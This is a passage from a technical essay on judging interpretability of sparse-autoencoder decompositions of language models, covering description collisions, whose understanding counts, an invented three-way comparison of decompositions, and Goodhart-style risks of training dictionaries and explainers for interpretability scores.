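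Still, collision shows a basic limit of the criterion. Williams and colleagues distinguish the content of a representation, such as plural nouns, from its vehicle, the neuron or direction that carries the content. Choosing a decomposition means choosing vehicles, but interpretability scores mostly test whether people or language models can identify the content. Two dictionaries could therefore have the same descriptions and scores but no directions in common.

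McCann proposes a discrimination score to detect descriptions that fit several features. For a feature f and a similar feature g, a language model judges whether a passage that activates only f or one that activates only g better fits f's description. A description that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of passages for each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as a single detection score, and McCann hasn't yet run it.

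His alternative, which takes less work, divides a feature's detection score by the number of features with the same label. A "plural nouns" feature with a score of 0.95 would drop to about 0.009. This seems too crude, because changing the label to "nouns in the plural" would restore the original score without improving anything.

### Whose understanding counts?

A minimum standard of legibility needs to specify an audience. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that an explanation interpretability researchers understand may be opaque to experts in the model's subject, and vice versa. For example, a biologist might immediately recognise a feature in a protein model that neither a lay rater nor an interpretability researcher could describe. The same feature would then fail if the standard were lay understanding but pass if it were the biologist's.

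High agreement between audiences can hide such differences. Suppose a lay rater and an expert each accept 80% of features, and give the same verdict on 80%. If they judged independently, they would still agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, is

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38,

where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The two audiences would accept the same number of features but often disagree about which ones.

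Whose understanding matters depends on the purpose of the decomposition. Lay understanding matters if a company has to explain a decision to the person it affects, and expert understanding matters if scientists want to learn from a model. For automated monitoring, it may be enough that a language model can interpret the features, provided that people can check its predictions about them.

Even the right audience may understand each part of a decomposition without understanding how the parts work together. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components. An SAE with 50 active features per token could have an excellent description of each feature, and still nobody could follow the combined explanation. Average interpretability scores don't measure whether people can follow it, because they average ratings of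 individual features.

### Choosing between three decompositions

In an invented example, three decompositions of the same layer reconstruct its activations equally well, and researchers have scored each one against its own null baseline. The causal score is the share of interventions whose effects the decomposition predicts correctly.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
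| Null baseline | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Excess over the baseline | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Causal score | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The choice depends on how the researchers use these numbers.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Highest interpretability score | A |
| Largest excess over the baseline | B |
| Highest causal score | C |
| Highest causal score, with legibility breaking near-ties | B |
| Interpretability score of at least 0.75, then highest causal score | B |

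The decomposition that ranks highest on raw scores is the worst at predicting interventions. A's baseline is nearly as legible as A, so a realist should give A little credit for its legibility.

The last two rules both choose B, but the pass mark does so partly by luck. It removes C before anyone runs a causal test, so it would choose B even if C predicted 95% of interventions. Using legibility as a tie-breaker would select C in that case, because its causal score would be clearly higher.

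To use interpretability as a tie-breaker, researchers have to define a near-tie, and they can base the definition on the precision of the causal test. With 500 interventions per decomposition, the gap of 0.02 between B and C has a standard error of about 0.03, so it could easily be noise. The gap of 0.15 between A and B is about five standard errors. Researchers would need roughly 8,000 interventions per decomposition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.02. If C were better by that much, they would have to decide whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of legibility.

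In a weighted average with weight w on the interpretability score and 1 − w on the causal score, C ranks first when w is below 10%, B when w is between 10% and about 56%, and A when w is higher. Someone building an automatic steering tool could reasonably choose C, but B is probably better if people need to read the features. Choosing A means giving the interpretability score more weight than the causal score, which is hard to justify if the goal is to understand the network.

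### Training for the score

Choosing the highest-scoring of a few finished decompositions inflates the score only slightly. If 20 dictionaries are equally good, the best score will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations too high through luck. With the standard deviation of 0.004 that Chanin found for SAEBench, that is less than 0.01. Training a system to maximise the score is riskier, because training can raise the score in ways that have nothing to do with the network.

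This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example about a language model's outputs.

| Output | How often it normally occurs | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
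| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

In normal use, the proxy score has a correlation of about 0.88 with true quality. But a system that maximises the proxy will always produce output 3, the worst one. A dictionary trained for legibility could likewise fill up with features that each respond to a single word, because such features are easy to describe.

So far, researchers have mostly used such scores to train explainers rather than dictionaries. He, Zhao and colleagues (*SAEExplainer*, 2026) trained a language model to describe SAE features from their directions. For each feature, this explainer generated several descriptions, and another language model wrote texts to fit each one. A description's reward was the feature's strongest activation on any of its texts. The team then trained the explainer to prefer descriptions with higher rewards, and repeated the process once with the improved explainer.

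The published description of one feature in Gemma 2 9B mentioned coding syntax and web development, but a text written from it didn't activate the feature at all. A new description mentioned the programming language Dart and some of its libraries, and a text written from it activated the feature strongly.

The training also improved results on a test it hadn't targeted. In one Gemma 2 9B layer, judges using the new descriptions recognised a feature's effects on the model's output 71% of the time, compared with 63% for descriptions by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new explainer did best on this test in five of six settings. Optimising for activation therefore doesn't always make descriptions worse in other respects. But the reward has a gap, because a description that leads to one text that activates the feature can get full reward even if it also fits many texts that don't.

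He and colleagues describe their explanations as more faithful, a word with two meanings in this field. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) calls an interpretation faithful if it accurately predicts when a feature is active. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) requires a faithful interpretation to track the network under relevant interventions. A better explainer can improve the description of a feature in either sense, but it can't make the decomposition more or less faithful, because the features stay the same. The explainer could still distort a comparison if researchers trained it on one decomposition's features and then used it to score another's.

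Flaws in the test data create another risk. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that the way researchers construct fuzzing tests can leave cues that reveal the answers. A rule that ignored the descriptions beat the language-model scorers on every stored fuzzing set the paper measured. The paper didn't show that these cues change the ranking of features, but a system trained on such data could learn to exploit the cues. The paper recommends reporting, alongside every score, the best result possible without reading the description.

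Evidence about tuning the dictionary itself is thinner. Jacquier and colleagues raised a legibility score without worsening reconstruction, and a separate measure based on human labels also improved. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs tended to be less interpretable with 128 active features than with 32. A different training loss kept the detection score almost the same at both levels without reducing explained variance. Neither result shows whether the features' causal accuracy changed. But Klotz and colleagues found that choosing the dictionary size that best matched human labels could yield features that responded poorly when the labelled attribute changed.

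*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined the trade-off by retraining a GPT-2 SAE for faithfulness. One method cut the number of features active on ordinary inputs to a fifth, another roughly doubled it, and reconstruction became slightly worse. Faithfulness therefore doesn't always require more active features, but their number is only a rough guide to legibility.

Nobody seems to have trained a dictionary directly on an autointerpretability score and then measured how much worse it did on causal tests. Such an experiment could gradually increase the weight on the interpretability score while keeping the causal test and a second evaluator out of training. If the interpretability score rose from 0.78 to 0.90 while the causal score fell from 0.70 to 0.55, training would have turned a dictionary like decomposition B into one like decomposition A.
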